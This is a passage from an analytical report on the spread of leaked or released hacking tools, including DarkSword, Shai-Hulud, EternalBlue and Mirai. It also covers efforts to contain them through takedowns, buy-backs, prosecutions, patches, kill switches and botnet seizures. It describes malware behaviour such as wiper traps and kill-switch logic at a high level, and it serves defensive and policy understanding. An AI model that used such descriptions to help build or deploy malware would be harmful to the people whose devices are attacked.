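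The next new user researchers identified was also Russian. On 26 March a group that the security company Proofpoint calls TA446 used hijacked accounts to send emails that linked to the kit. One went to Leonid Volkov, a prominent Russian opposition politician. Proofpoint had never seen TA446 attack Apple devices and said the leaked kit had made this possible, according to The Hacker News (2026). Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users* adds that the group's activity does not overlap with that of the Russian group in Ukraine. TA446 is another name for Callisto, the group that had emailed Hacking Team's leaked spyware a decade earlier.

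Censys' *What Is DarkSword?* (2026), based on the company's internet scans, provides the best evidence of wider use. By the end of July, Censys had counted at least seven, and probably eight, unrelated operators. Some may have had the kit before the leak, so the count doesn't show that seven new groups took it up. Censys also matched 27 servers and 180 websites to DarkSword, but one Chinese-speaking operator ran well over a hundred sites, most of them behind fake sign-in pages for Amazon's cloud service.

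An earlier scan shows why the number of sites is a poor guide to the number of operators. In April Censys fetched files from 100 websites. It found only one version of the modules that steal passwords and files, but 14 versions of the loader. Two combinations of files accounted for 63 of the 100 sites. Censys concluded that one operator was running a few configurations on a large scale. Almost half of the sites served none of the kit's known core files when Censys checked.

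The code still had its Russian comments, so this operator was using the leaked kit and had not rewritten it. The Hacker News (2026) notes that a server in Singapore, since taken offline, also held a control panel for Coruna. A kit that Google had first seen used by a surveillance company's customer was now on the same machine as one from GitHub.

In August iVerify found a new version of DarkSword, called P7, on a bank employee's iPhone. According to Schwarzenbach (2026), in *Gefahr für iPhones*, the attackers had improved the spyware that runs after a break-in but added no new vulnerabilities. IBTimes UK's *Unpatched iPhones Are Being Targeted by P7 DarkSword Spyware* (2026) reports that the spyware searched for cryptocurrency wallets and could copy the iPhone's saved passwords. On 1 October Abdullahi (2026), in *Fake iPhone Duo Preorders Launch DarkSword Exploit Attempts*, described a fake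 shopping page that tried the kit on visitors who wanted to order a new iPhone.

A Ukrainian government report from September also lists DarkSword among the tools used against the country, according to *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026). This is weaker evidence that the kit spread, because the attacks in the report resemble those of the Russian group that had it before the leak.

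CyberScoop reported that when DarkSword appeared on GitHub, some security experts feared mass infections of iPhones, while others pointed to the strength of Apple's defences. iVerify (2026), which sells iPhone security products, had estimated that up to 270 million devices were running the affected versions. That figure is an upper limit on the phones DarkSword could attack, and an attacker still had to get each owner to visit a malicious page.

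Later reports show that more groups have used the kit, including criminals, but none gives the number of infected phones. DarkSword is not a worm, so its spread among attackers is a poor guide to the number of victims.

### What the tools that spread had in common

The table sets these cases beside EternalBlue and Mirai.

| Tool | How it became available | Ready to run? | What limited the targets | What users gained | Known reuse |
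|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Leak, 2011 | No, source code | Getting malware onto a computer | Money from bank accounts | Citadel, KINS and others |
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | Leak, July 2015 | Yes | Browsers without the patch | Access to computers | Several exploit kits within days |
| Hacking Team's spyware | Leak, July 2015 | Partly | Getting malware onto a computer | Secrets | A few spying groups over five years |
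| Mirai | Release, September 2016 | Nearly, source code | Devices with known passwords | Paid DDoS attacks | 116 named branches by October 2018 |
| Vault 7 | Leak, from March 2017 | No, mostly documents | Depended on the tool | Secrets | One tool, reused in 2022 |
| EternalBlue | Leak, April 2017 | Yes | Windows without the patch | Ransom, sabotage, cryptocurrency | WannaCry, NotPetya and others |
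| Babuk | Leak, September 2021 | No, source code | Getting into a network | Ransom | Ten families by May 2023 |
| LockBit builder | Leak, September 2022 | Yes | Getting into a network | Ransom | 312 samples |
| Coruna | Unknown, probably resale | Yes | iPhones on iOS 13 to 17.2.1 | Secrets, then cryptocurrency | Three groups during 2025 |
| DarkSword | Several customers, then a leak in March 2026 | Yes | iPhones on iOS 18.4 to 18.7 | Secrets, then cryptocurrency | At least seven operators by July 2026 |

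How soon others used a leaked tool depended mostly on whether it was ready to run. The Flash exploit, the LockBit builder and DarkSword each had new users within days. Developers took longer to use the source code of Zeus and Babuk because they had to turn it into a product, and most of Babuk's ESXi descendants took about a year to appear. Mirai's source code was quicker to use than the others' because an operator only had to change a few settings and compile it. Hive's source code included no way to break into a system, and nobody reported a modified copy for nearly five years.

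Published source code is not always usable. Calleja and colleagues collected 516 samples and discarded 11.6 per cent because they would not compile, needed an environment the researchers didn't have, or were fakes. They got the other 456 working, mostly without help from the people who wrote them.

Skill matters mainly when a tool is not ready to use. Proofpoint reports that TA446 gained access to a type of device it had never attacked before simply by copying files. The same may be true of LockBit builder users who kept its default settings. A published tool therefore attracts both people who could not have made it and people who could but prefer to save time. The groups behind WannaCry and NotPetya were probably of the second kind.

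An exploit loses targets as devices are updated. Browsers with Flash were updated quickly, but Coruna's owners found enough outdated iPhones to make the kit worthwhile two years after Apple had patched the newest browser flaw it used. Zeus, Babuk and LockBit did not depend on any particular vulnerability. Their users tricked people into running a program or broke into networks in other ways, so no patch could eliminate their targets. This helps explain why criminals could keep developing such code for years.

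Money explains who took up the tools. Bank thieves and ransomware gangs can earn something from nearly any victim, so they have reason to use a tool as widely as they can. Spies target particular people and have reason to keep a tool secret. The Russian group that used Coruna attacked only selected visitors, while the criminals who later used it attacked everybody. Hacking Team's spyware and the CIA's Hive were made for long, discreet surveillance, which has fewer customers. Profit wasn't the only motive, though, as NotPetya's creators wanted to do damage.

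The causes of spread are hard to separate in these cases. EternalBlue was ready to run, had a vast number of targets, suited criminals and needed little skill, so any of the four could explain its spread. The Vault 7 documents had almost none of these advantages. The best comparison is within the Hacking Team leak, because the exploit and the spyware came out on the same day and received the same publicity. But they still differed in how ready they were to use and how many people could profit from them.

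### How often a leak leads to reuse

The table probably makes reuse look more common than it is, because journalists and security companies write about leaked tools when somebody attacks people with them and rarely write about tools that nobody picks up. In an extreme case, the source code of Carbanak, malware used to rob banks, sat on VirusTotal for two years before researchers at FireEye noticed it in 2019. Nobody has published a list of its descendants comparable to the one for Zeus.

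Looking at leaks that were famous before anyone had reused them helps reduce this bias. The Shadow Brokers, Hacking Team and Vault 7 leaks all made headlines for what they revealed about their owners. Each contained many tools, and people are known to have reused only some of them. Of the 12 Windows exploits in the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 batch, the four that attacked Windows file sharing account for nearly all the documented reuse. Even EpMo, whose flaw was still unpatched at the time, has no comparable record of reuse. Most of the tools in these leaks therefore seem not to have spread, even though all three are famous examples of leaks with consequences.

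The MalSource collection gives a different kind of evidence, because Calleja and colleagues gathered whatever source code they could find, whether or not anyone was known to have reused it. Their 456 samples came from 428 families and dated from 1975 to 2016. They found many pieces of code that appeared in more than one family, ranging from a few lines to several thousand. The shared pieces fell into four groups:

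- code for avoiding analysis, such as routines that switch off antivirus programs;
- the core of an attack, including the instructions that run after a break-in and the routines that spread the malware;
- lists of data, such as passwords and internet addresses;
- code for handling file formats, network protocols and the operating system.

This kind of copying is easy to overlook because a program that borrows a password list or a spreading routine gets a new name, and people reading about the attack are unlikely to connect it to the earlier leak. Counting named descendants therefore understates reuse, a bias in the opposite direction from the selection effect.

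Malware normally circulates as compiled programs, and Calleja and colleagues acknowledge that the source code that becomes available is "strongly biased towards classical viruses and early specimens". Of their 456 samples, 318 are viruses, and 61 per cent date from 1995 to 2005, when many malware authors published their code in magazines and on websites to impress one another. Shared code from that period may reflect this open exchange, so it is weak evidence of how often modern criminals use a leak. Matching code also does not show which author copied from the other, or whether both copied from a third source.

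Nobody has a list of every leak, so nobody can say what proportion spread. The known cases show that a tool can spread quickly when it is ready to run and many people can gain from using it, but hardly anyone may use other tools from the same leak. Someone may also start using a neglected tool later. People who downloaded the leaked Hacking Team files in 2015 still had them five years later, when Kaspersky found the company's firmware code in a spying campaign.

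## Retrieving copies: takedowns, purchases and prosecutions

In August 2016, more than a year after the Hacking Team leak, people could still download parts of it, including the company's collection of exploits, from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The news site Motherboard pointed this out because GitHub had just removed files from the Shadow Brokers but had never removed the Hacking Team files.

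Websites have deleted copies of leaked or released tools, US intelligence officials have tried to buy stolen ones back, and prosecutors have charged the people who took, sold or published them. What each attempt could achieve depended on how many copies it could reach.

### The first Shadow Brokers files

The Shadow Brokers used Pastebin, GitHub, Tumblr and Dropbox for their first post, on Saturday 13 August 2016, according to the intelligence blog Electrospaces (2016). GitHub removed the group's page late on Monday afternoon, CyberScoop reported.

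GitHub removed the Shadow Brokers' files because of the auction, not because the exploits were dangerous. GitHub's terms forbid the sale of stolen property, and the group was asking for 1 million bitcoin, then worth about $568 million, to publish more. Motherboard reported that government pressure played no part. GitHub had left the Hacking Team files up because nobody was selling them there.

The removal did little to stop distribution. The GitHub page had linked to copies on other file-sharing services, and some of those links still worked. All four sites have since closed or deleted the original posts, but that did not affect anyone who had already downloaded the files.

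The sites had an unusually good chance to contain one of the encrypted files, because nobody who downloaded it could open it until the Shadow Brokers published the password nearly eight months later. If the sites could have deleted every copy in that time, the contents would have stayed secret.

### Shai-Hulud and its copies

Ten years later, GitHub removed the released worm Shai-Hulud soon after it was posted, but other people still got copies. The worm spreads through software developers. It steals their passwords and access tokens (digital keys that let a program use an account), then uses them to publish infected updates to software the developers maintain. A group called TeamPCP used it against several open-source projects in the first half of 2026.

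On 12 May 2026, several GitHub accounts that the group had probably hijacked hosted what appears to be the worm's complete source code, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026). Datadog found that the code contained 19 of the 22 techniques earlier reports had attributed to TeamPCP, so it was very nearly the group's own working tool.

Jha seems to have released Mirai's source code to hide among its other users, whereas TeamPCP openly wanted other people to attack with its worm. The group supplied detailed instructions and promised money to people who used the code, according to SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm’s Source Code*.

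GitHub took the pages down soon afterwards, but several users had already made forks, which are copies of a project under another account. Datadog had a copy too. GitHub can delete forks, because they are on its own servers, but not copies that people have downloaded.

Datadog published digital fingerprints of the source files, which other sites could use to recognise exact copies. Programs built from those files are much harder to recognise, because each build scrambles the program's text with a new random key. Two copies of the worm built from the same source code therefore look different.

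The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, wrote that modified forks of the code were running within hours. Security Affairs' *Shai-Hulud worm copycats emerge after source code leak* reports that the security company Ox Security found an attacker who had published four malicious packages on npm, a site that distributes JavaScript code. One was a direct clone of Shai-Hulud, though simpler. These are only a few packages from one attacker, but they show that removing the code quickly did not keep it from people who wanted it.

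### Whether Miasma came from Shai-Hulud

In June 2026 the source code of another toolkit, Miasma, appeared briefly on GitHub, again through hijacked developer accounts. Researchers at the security company SafeDep think somebody published it deliberately, following the example of Shai-Hulud, according to Windows Report's *Miasma Malware Source Code Leaks on GitHub After Supply Chain Attacks*. Attackers were already using Miasma, and researchers had linked it to a break-in that affected 73 of Microsoft's GitHub projects.

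Windows Report says that Miasma is considered an "evolution" of Shai-Hulud. This could mean they share code, authors or only ideas, and the article cites no code comparison. According to published descriptions, though, both toolkits steal developers' logins to infect software packages, send stolen data through GitHub and tamper with the settings of AI coding assistants.

Shai-Hulud and Miasma also share an unusual trap. They check every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still works and delete the victim's files if someone has revoked it. Shai-Hulud keeps checking for 24 hours and Miasma for up to 72.

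Miasma can also infect Ruby packages and move between machines on a network, abilities that Datadog did not describe in Shai-Hulud. It relies on GitHub to receive commands and send out stolen data, whereas Shai-Hulud used GitHub as a fallback when its own server failed.

Miasma is therefore probably a variant of Shai-Hulud, but it may not have resulted from the May release. TeamPCP, or someone working with it, could have developed Miasma from a private copy. Comparing their source code line by line could confirm that Miasma descends from Shai-Hulud, but might not show where Miasma's makers got their copy.

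### The attempt to buy back the NSA's files

In early 2017 US intelligence officials tried to buy stolen NSA files from a Russian intermediary. The Intercept's *U.S. Secretly Negotiated With Russians to Buy Stolen NSA Documents* (2018) and the New York Times revealed the attempt a year later. Both relied largely on unnamed sources, though the Intercept also had documents summarising the negotiations.

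Officials first approached an American go-between in late December 2016. The go-between found a hacker in Germany who claimed to have some of the data and who correctly predicted several of the Shadow Brokers' releases. The talks failed because the hacker wanted immunity from prosecution but would not give the Americans full identification.

That contact led to the Russian, who was thought to have ties to Russian intelligence. At a meeting in Berlin in March 2017, he agreed to sell the files. To show him that the US government was behind the offer, officials told him in advance what the NSA would post on Twitter, and when. At 12:30 pm on 20 June the agency posted a remark about Samuel Morse's telegraph patent, and it sent signals this way for the rest of the year.

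The first files he supplied, in May, included material the Shadow Brokers had already published. According to the Times, as summarised in CBS News' *CIA calls report of $100K payment to Russian "fictional"*, he cut his price from $10 million to $1 million, and in September somebody delivered $100,000 in cash to a Berlin hotel room. He then produced material about Donald Trump, which the officials said they did not want.

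The CIA said the report that it had lost $100,000 was "fictional". Matthew Rosenberg, who wrote the Times article, replied that he had not named the CIA as the source of the money. The Intercept could not establish whether the negotiations had recovered any significant amount of NSA data, or whether the Russian was acting for his government.

In WFAE's *How U.S. Spies Tried And Failed To Retrieve Stolen Cyberweapons* (2018), Rosenberg explained that the NSA did not know exactly which tools it had lost. By buying even some of them, the agency could learn what was missing and take protective measures. This aim was more modest and more realistic than getting every copy back.

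A purchase could not have proved that no other copy existed. Unlike a stolen painting, a file stays with the seller unless they delete it. The Russian could have deleted a copy in front of the Americans, or given them his computer, and still had another copy on a memory stick or with an accomplice.

EternalBlue had been public for five months by the time of the reported payment, so even an honest seller could not have withdrawn it. The NSA could still have learned from a purchase which flaws to report to software makers, as it had reported the EternalBlue flaw to Microsoft. A patch protects against copies that nobody has found.

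### What prosecutors could recover

Prosecution can punish a person and may discourage others, but it recalls code only if investigators recover the files or stop further copying. The table compares the sentences in five cases with what happened to the files.

| Defendant | What the defendant did | Sentence | What happened to the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Martin | Kept classified files from several agencies at home | 9 years in prison, 2019 | Agents recovered them from his house and car |
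| Nghia Pho | Took NSA files home | 66 months in prison, 2018 | Russian hackers reportedly copied some |
| Joshua Schulte | Sent CIA files to WikiLeaks | 40 years in prison, 2024, partly for other crimes | WikiLeaks published them in 26 batches |
| Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman | Created Mirai; Jha released its source code | 5 years' probation each, 2018 | The source code remained public |
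| Peter Williams | Sold eight exploit components | 87 months in prison, 2026 | No reported return |

The government came closest to retrieving every copy in the case of Martin, the contractor who had once been the main suspect in the Shadow Brokers leak. He took material home from the late 1990s until August 2016. Officials never found proof that he had shared it, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019). Even so, prosecutors told the court that crimes like his often force the government to treat the material as compromised and to change or abandon secret programmes, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*.

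Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, wrote to the judge before Pho's sentencing that when people keep classified material outside secure premises, the government cannot be certain that it is still secret (NSA, 2018). Even when agents find a file, they cannot show that nobody copied it first.

Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking unit, took files home from 2010 to 2015, according to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*. Rogers wrote that some of the material had been on internet-connected devices, and that the agency had to abandon "certain important initiatives" as a result.

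The NSA's caution was probably justified. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) cites a New York Times report in which unnamed officials said Russian hackers were believed to have stolen the files by exploiting antivirus software on Pho's home computer. The government did not mention a theft in its complaint against Pho. If the officials were right, seizing everything in his house would still have left a copy in Russia.

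Schulte's case shows that an investigation can do little once somebody else has the files. He copied the CIA hacking unit's entire archive in April 2016, sent it to WikiLeaks, and had wiped his drives by 5 May, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. The FBI searched his flat in March 2017, the month WikiLeaks began publishing the files, but WikiLeaks kept publishing until November.

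While in jail, Schulte used smuggled phones to send classified information to a reporter. His 40-year sentence also covered child abuse images, contempt of court and lying to the FBI, so it is a poor guide to how courts punish leaks alone.

The Mirai case shows that even a cooperative author cannot recall released code. Jha, White and Norman avoided prison in Alaska because they had helped the FBI extensively with other investigations. The court sentenced each of them to probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*. Jha spent hundreds of hours helping investigators, but he could not tell them who had downloaded the code from the forum.

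The investigation may also have prompted the release, which gave dozens of other operators the botnet's code. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the FBI had questioned Jha and White weeks before they published it.

Operation Zero was the broker that bought Williams's exploits, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*. The US Treasury sanctioned its network, according to Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026). Sanctions can make it harder for the broker to do business, but they do not make it return the exploits or name the customers who received them.

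The Justice Department presented Williams's sentence as a warning to others, as it had Martin's. Such sentences may prevent some future leaks, which matters because leaked copies are hard to recover. The size of this effect is unknown, since nobody can count the employees who considered taking files and decided against it.

### The case for removing files anyway

Removing a file from a website may still help if it delays attackers or keeps the file from some of them. Security researchers argued about this in March 2021, when attackers were using flaws in Microsoft Exchange to break into email servers. Chinese state-linked groups had used the flaws first, and criminals followed.

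A researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted proof-of-concept code on GitHub showing how to exploit a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange Server. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code because attackers were actively using the flaw, according to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*. Critics replied that Microsoft had already published a patch and that GitHub had allowed similar code for flaws in other companies' products.

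The security company Malwarebytes (2021) had some sympathy with GitHub, because tens of thousands of servers still lacked the patch. Some attackers already had their own exploits, but public code helps criminals who have not written one, and people with hardly any skill can use a complete exploit. A delay of a few days also gives owners time to install the patch.

WannaCry gives this argument some support, since its developers probably copied part of RiskSense's code. But that code had been public for only three days, so only a removal within those days could have made a difference.

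Malwarebytes also pointed out that removing code has limited effect, because somebody will usually have copied it already and other people can write their own. The security company Praetorian published its method for doing this, which was to compare Microsoft's software before and after the patch to find what had changed. Nguyen had left errors in his code so that it needed small changes before it would work, which would stop a beginner but not an experienced programmer.

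Tenable, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, argues against removal in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*. It says defenders lost the chance to study Nguyen's code while attackers shared it on underground forums. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told CyberScoop that published exploits also push organisations to install patches. Others answered that small organisations often cannot install them quickly.

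Removal harms defenders less when researchers get a copy first, as Datadog did with Shai-Hulud, and then publish what they learn. In 2021, Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary similarly urged researchers to keep exploit code private and publish advice on defence. But security staff elsewhere then depend on what those researchers choose to share.

GitHub changed its rules in June 2021 after a month of public discussion. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), it explicitly allowed research code that attackers could also use, and said it would assume that people posted it with good intentions. It bans using its site to support attacks directly, for example by delivering malware to victims. Users can appeal removals.

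GitHub's current rules also allow it to restrict research code in rare cases of very widespread abuse. It usually does this by requiring people to log in to see the code, which can stop malware from fetching a file automatically during an attack but still lets researchers with an account read it. It deletes the code only as a last resort. The restrictions are temporary where possible, and GitHub states that they are not meant to purge a file or its copies permanently, so it is not attempting a recall in either of the first two senses.

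Neither side in the 2021 argument measured how many attackers the removal stopped. Removal probably matters most for tools that are ready to run, such as the copy of DarkSword posted in March 2026, because their new users include people who could not write an exploit themselves. It probably matters less for source code such as Shai-Hulud's, because the people most likely to build something new from it are also the most able to find another copy.

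## Disabling what runs: patches, kill switches and botnet seizures

Microsoft's March 2017 patch protected a computer from EternalBlue no matter how many people had a copy of the exploit. Even when defenders cannot get the copies back, they can reduce the number of machines on which the code runs or could run.

Patching a machine or changing its password makes the attack fail there. Seizing a command server, or arresting the person who controls it, stops the operator from giving orders. Some malware also contains a feature that lets an outsider stop it, as WannaCry did. None of these measures alters the published code, so anyone who has Mirai's source code can still start a new botnet.

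### Patching Windows

Microsoft's patch completely closes the flaw behind EternalBlue, as the antivirus company Avast explains, but on many versions of Windows someone has to install it. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch's release and NotPetya 105 days after, and many machines were still unpatched each time.

Within a day of the WannaCry outbreak, Microsoft offered everyone the patch for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported. Until then, only customers who paid for special support could get fixes for these versions. The release helped owners who had no other way to remove the flaw, but the National Audit Office reported that most of the infected devices in England's health service ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been free for two months.

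It is hard to say how many machines stayed exposed in later years, because internet scans have the same limits as in the DoublePulsar counts, but later attacks show that some did. In August 2018, nearly 17 months after the patch, a WannaCry variant stopped production at factories of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

### How an exploit decays

Decay is the fall over time in the share of targets an exploit still works on. It begins when owners install a patch and continues as they replace old machines or disconnect them from the internet.

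In *A Matter of Time*, the cyber conflict researcher Max Smeets argues that cyberweapons can cause harm only temporarily, and that in this they differ from other weapons in kind as well as degree. How long a cyberweapon stays effective depends on the type of vulnerability it exploits, the access it needs and its payload (the part that does the damage), as well as on who is attacking and who is defending.

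Smeets concludes that short-lived cyberweapons favour great powers, change allies' reasons for cooperating, and require a different pattern of funding from conventional arms. Smeets adds that their short life may explain why states use them less than they use hacking tools for spying. The argument about great powers makes sense if only a rich state can keep replacing tools that expire.

*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains that an attacker can reuse a cyberweapon, even against the same target, until the victim has noticed the attack, found the flaw, worked out how to recognise the weapon, and created and installed a patch. The attacker can gain time by making the weapon harder to detect. Some writers therefore oversimplify when they say that a cyberweapon works only once because the victim will patch the flaw after the first attack. The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five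 years before Microsoft patched the flaw.

The end of the process also takes longer than "short-lived" suggests, because owners differ so much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a flaw affects 1,000,000 machines on the day the patch comes out. The owners of 950,000 of them do install updates, but slowly, so that half of those still waiting install the patch each month. Nobody ever updates the other 50,000. After *t* months, the share of machines on which the exploit still works is:

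share = 0.05 + 0.95 × (1/2)^*t*

| Months after the patch (illustrative) | Machines still waiting for the patch | Machines nobody will update | Share on which the exploit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950,000 | 50,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 475,000 | 50,000 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 237,500 | 50,000 | 28.8% |
| 6 | 14,844 | 50,000 | 6.5% |
| 12 | 232 | 50,000 | 5.0% |
| 60 | 0 | 50,000 | 5.0% |

In the example, about 50,000 machines are still vulnerable after 12 months, almost 90 times the 570 or so that would remain if the share had kept falling at the pace of the first two months. Judging by those two months alone, anyone would expect the exploit to be almost useless within a year. Patching will never reduce the 50,000, which falls only when people scrap the machines. If they scrapped a fifth of the remaining machines every year, about 16,000 would still be in use after five years.

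The value of the last 5 per cent depends on the attacker. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry will probably find that its staff have installed the patch, while a criminal who wants any machine that can mine cryptocurrency has 50,000 to choose from. Smeets's argument therefore fits the NSA better than the criminals who later used its tools. EternalBlue lost much of its value to the agency in March 2017, but people who did not care whose computer they reached could go on using it.

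A fall in the number of vulnerable machines hinders worms more than other malware. When the share of machines still vulnerable has fallen from 100 to 5 per cent, a worm that tries random addresses needs 20 times as many attempts to find each victim, and each victim then spreads the worm more slowly too. An old exploit can therefore stay useful for years without causing another outbreak on the scale of WannaCry.

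A scholar in War on the Rocks suggested that the effects of escaped cyberweapons may be temporary, even if the weapons inspire copycats. The example of a single Windows flaw supports this up to a point. The argument applies less well to Mirai because it assumes that nobody adds new vulnerable machines, but manufacturers kept selling devices with weak passwords.

### The WannaCry kill switch

WannaCry first tried to contact a web address that was a long string of apparently random letters. It shut down if it got a reply, and otherwise went on to spread and encrypt files. When the attack began on 12 May 2017, nobody had registered the address, so there was no reply.

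Marcus Hutchins, a British malware researcher, noticed the address that afternoon and registered it for about ten dollars. He often registered addresses he found in malware so that infected machines would contact his server and he could count them. He learned only afterwards that he had stopped the worm.

Copies already running could still attack other computers, but on each newly infected computer the worm now got a response from the address and shut down before encrypting files or looking for more victims. The kill switch did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted or remove the flaw the worm exploited. It also failed in offices where computers could not reach the web directly or administrators had blocked the address because they thought it was dangerous.

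WannaCry's developers have never explained why they included the check. Hutchins thought it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run suspicious programs in a closed test environment that answers every web request, so malware can detect the test by requesting an address that should not exist. Careful developers use a new address each time. WannaCry always requested the same one, so once Hutchins registered it, every computer with an internet connection looked like a test environment.

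Alternatively, the worm's creators may have wanted a way to stop it themselves. This explanation is less convincing because they had not registered the address, so anyone who read the code could have done so first. Neither explanation is proven.

Nothing else in the worm depended on the kill switch's check, so the worm could work without it. Within days researchers found versions that used a different address, which they also registered, and one in which somebody had disabled the check. That version could spread, but its ransomware was damaged and did not run. Even so, it showed that a kill switch protects people only against copies that contain it.

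The kill switch also works only while somebody keeps the address online. Later that month, people used Mirai botnets to flood it with traffic, apparently to start the worm spreading again. NotPetya, which appeared six weeks after WannaCry, had no such address to register.

### Why Mirai's infections fell

Mirai had no comparable weakness, yet the number of infected devices fell from about 600,000 at the end of November 2016 to about 100,000 three months later. Two separate changes seem to have caused the drop, one among home routers in Europe and the other among devices in South America and Asia.

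Daniel Kaye's variant had infected the routers in Europe. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that Deutsche Telekom could fix its routers remotely through an automatic update mechanism, without asking hundreds of thousands of households to do anything. Infections did not disappear at once, perhaps because the routers had to restart before the patch took effect. Other European operators, including Eircom in Ireland and TalkTalk in Britain, had suddenly appeared among the networks with the most infections, but they had dropped back by 10 December.

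Police arrested Kaye on 23 February 2017. Infections in Europe had already been low for more than two months, so patching explains the drop much better than the arrest does.

Antonakakis and colleagues compared the number of infected devices on each network on 21 September 2016 and 28 February 2017. Networks where the number fell lost a total of 232,698 infected devices, while the others gained only 10,500.

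| Network | Fall in infected devices | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|
| Telefónica Colombia | 38,589 | 98.5% |
| VNPT (Vietnam) | 16,791 | 90.2% |
| Claro | 14,150 | 80.2% |

These three networks account for about 30 per cent of the total fall. Infections almost vanished at Telefónica's Colombian company but rose at its Argentine one. The fall should have been more even if owners had simply restarted or replaced their cameras, so the researchers suspect that certain operators acted, though they did not observe what any operator did.

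Operators may have caused the fall in infected devices by blocking the Telnet connections Mirai used to log in to them. Mirai did not survive a restart, so a device that restarted behind such a block would stay clean unless an infected device on the same network reached it. A block could also have made the fall look larger than it was, because the researchers counted infected devices by the probes they sent out. An operator that stopped those probes from leaving its network would have hidden infected devices as well as protecting clean ones.

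A small number of network operators could block traffic to many of the infected devices, because the ten networks with the most infections held 44.3 per cent of the total and the top hundred held 78.6 per cent. An operator can block traffic to a camera without knowing who owns it. Manufacturers usually cannot contact the owners, as Antonakakis and colleagues note, because few buyers register such devices.

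### The botnet seizures of 2025 and 2026

Police can seize a command server without finding any of the infected devices, which leaves those devices free for somebody else to take over.

Other botnets seem to have captured Rapper Bot's devices after US authorities took it down in August 2025. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, developed and ran the botnet, which attacked targets in more than 80 countries. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* reports that after the US authorities took down a powerful botnet that month, other botnets captured its devices and used them in new attacks within days. Nokia, whose Deepfield division sells protection against DDoS attacks, does not name the botnet there, but the date and description fit Rapper Bot.

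The largest operation, on 19 March 2026, targeted the Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. US agents seized internet domains, virtual servers and other equipment, while Canadian and German police acted against the botnets' suspected operators. According to the US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four had infected more than three million devices, and Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands. The stated aim was to cut communications within the botnets, prevent further infections, and limit or eliminate their ability to attack.

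Kimwolf had already lost some of its advantage. It had spread quickly through a flaw in residential proxy software that let a customer of the proxy service take control of the device carrying the traffic. On 2 January the security company Synthient published the flaw, helping proxy companies fix their software but also showing other botnets how to spread. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets then copied its method.

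Measurements after the March operation show that the police achieved part of their aim.

| Measure | Before the operation | After the operation | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisuru's reported command addresses | Baseline | 9% remained active; total reported more than doubled within four months | Censys |
| Kimwolf | One very large botnet | Inactive, but more than 20 smaller botnets replaced it | Nokia |
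| Devices in a typical attack | Hundreds of thousands | 20,000 to 30,000 | Nokia |
| Devices taking part in DDoS attacks each day | About 1 million in mid-2025 | 8 to 9 million in June 2026 | Nokia |
| Android devices with an exposed debugging service, Kimwolf's main target | Rising over the previous year | Fell by more than 500, then returned to about the level of a year earlier | Censys |

The two Aisuru figures in Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* can both be right, because the 9 per cent is the share of old servers that survived, while the total includes new ones. If they are, Aisuru's operators or their successors added at least as many servers as they had before. Censys took the addresses from ThreatFox, a public database to which anyone can submit reports, and warns that they show only the direction of change. A well-publicised police operation may also prompt more reports, so the number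 of servers could have grown less than the number of reports.

The increase to 8 or 9 million devices is weaker evidence that the operation failed. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) reports it as the change over a whole year, so a large part of it may have happened before March. Censys repeats the figure alongside the takedown, which can make the increase look like a result of it.

Nokia's most encouraging finding is that the biggest attacks became rarer. The new botnets compete for the same devices, so each controls fewer, but together they launch at least as many attacks a day as before. The residential proxy networks also recovered, with their control servers back to their earlier level within weeks.

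The share of this traffic coming from the United States fell sharply and stayed low, while Brazil replaced much of it. It is unclear how much of the American decline the March seizures caused. In its chart, Nokia links the decline to the disruption of IPIDEA, a residential proxy service whose domains Google had acted against separately.

Another botnet was ready to take over before the seizures. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) reports that on 18 March Nokia's researchers described new Mirai-based malware that had infected tens of thousands of Android television boxes and was removing rival malware from them. When police disable a botnet, they also remove a competitor that would have defended its devices against other malware.

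Botnet operators can also make their servers harder to seize. Pulsedive cites reports that, after Google's action, Kimwolf moved to I2P, an anonymous network with no central server, possibly to avoid another takedown.

Internet providers can block infected devices from contacting their command servers without seizing anything. Nokia describes a customer that stopped about a terabit per second of outgoing attack traffic by setting up about 200 filters for known command servers. A Latin American provider saw a similar drop when it first turned on such filters in May 2026. Nokia sells this kind of product, so it has an interest in the result, but blocking contact with a command server should stop a device from receiving commands just as seizing the server does. However, the provider must keep the list of servers up to date, and the malware stays on the device.

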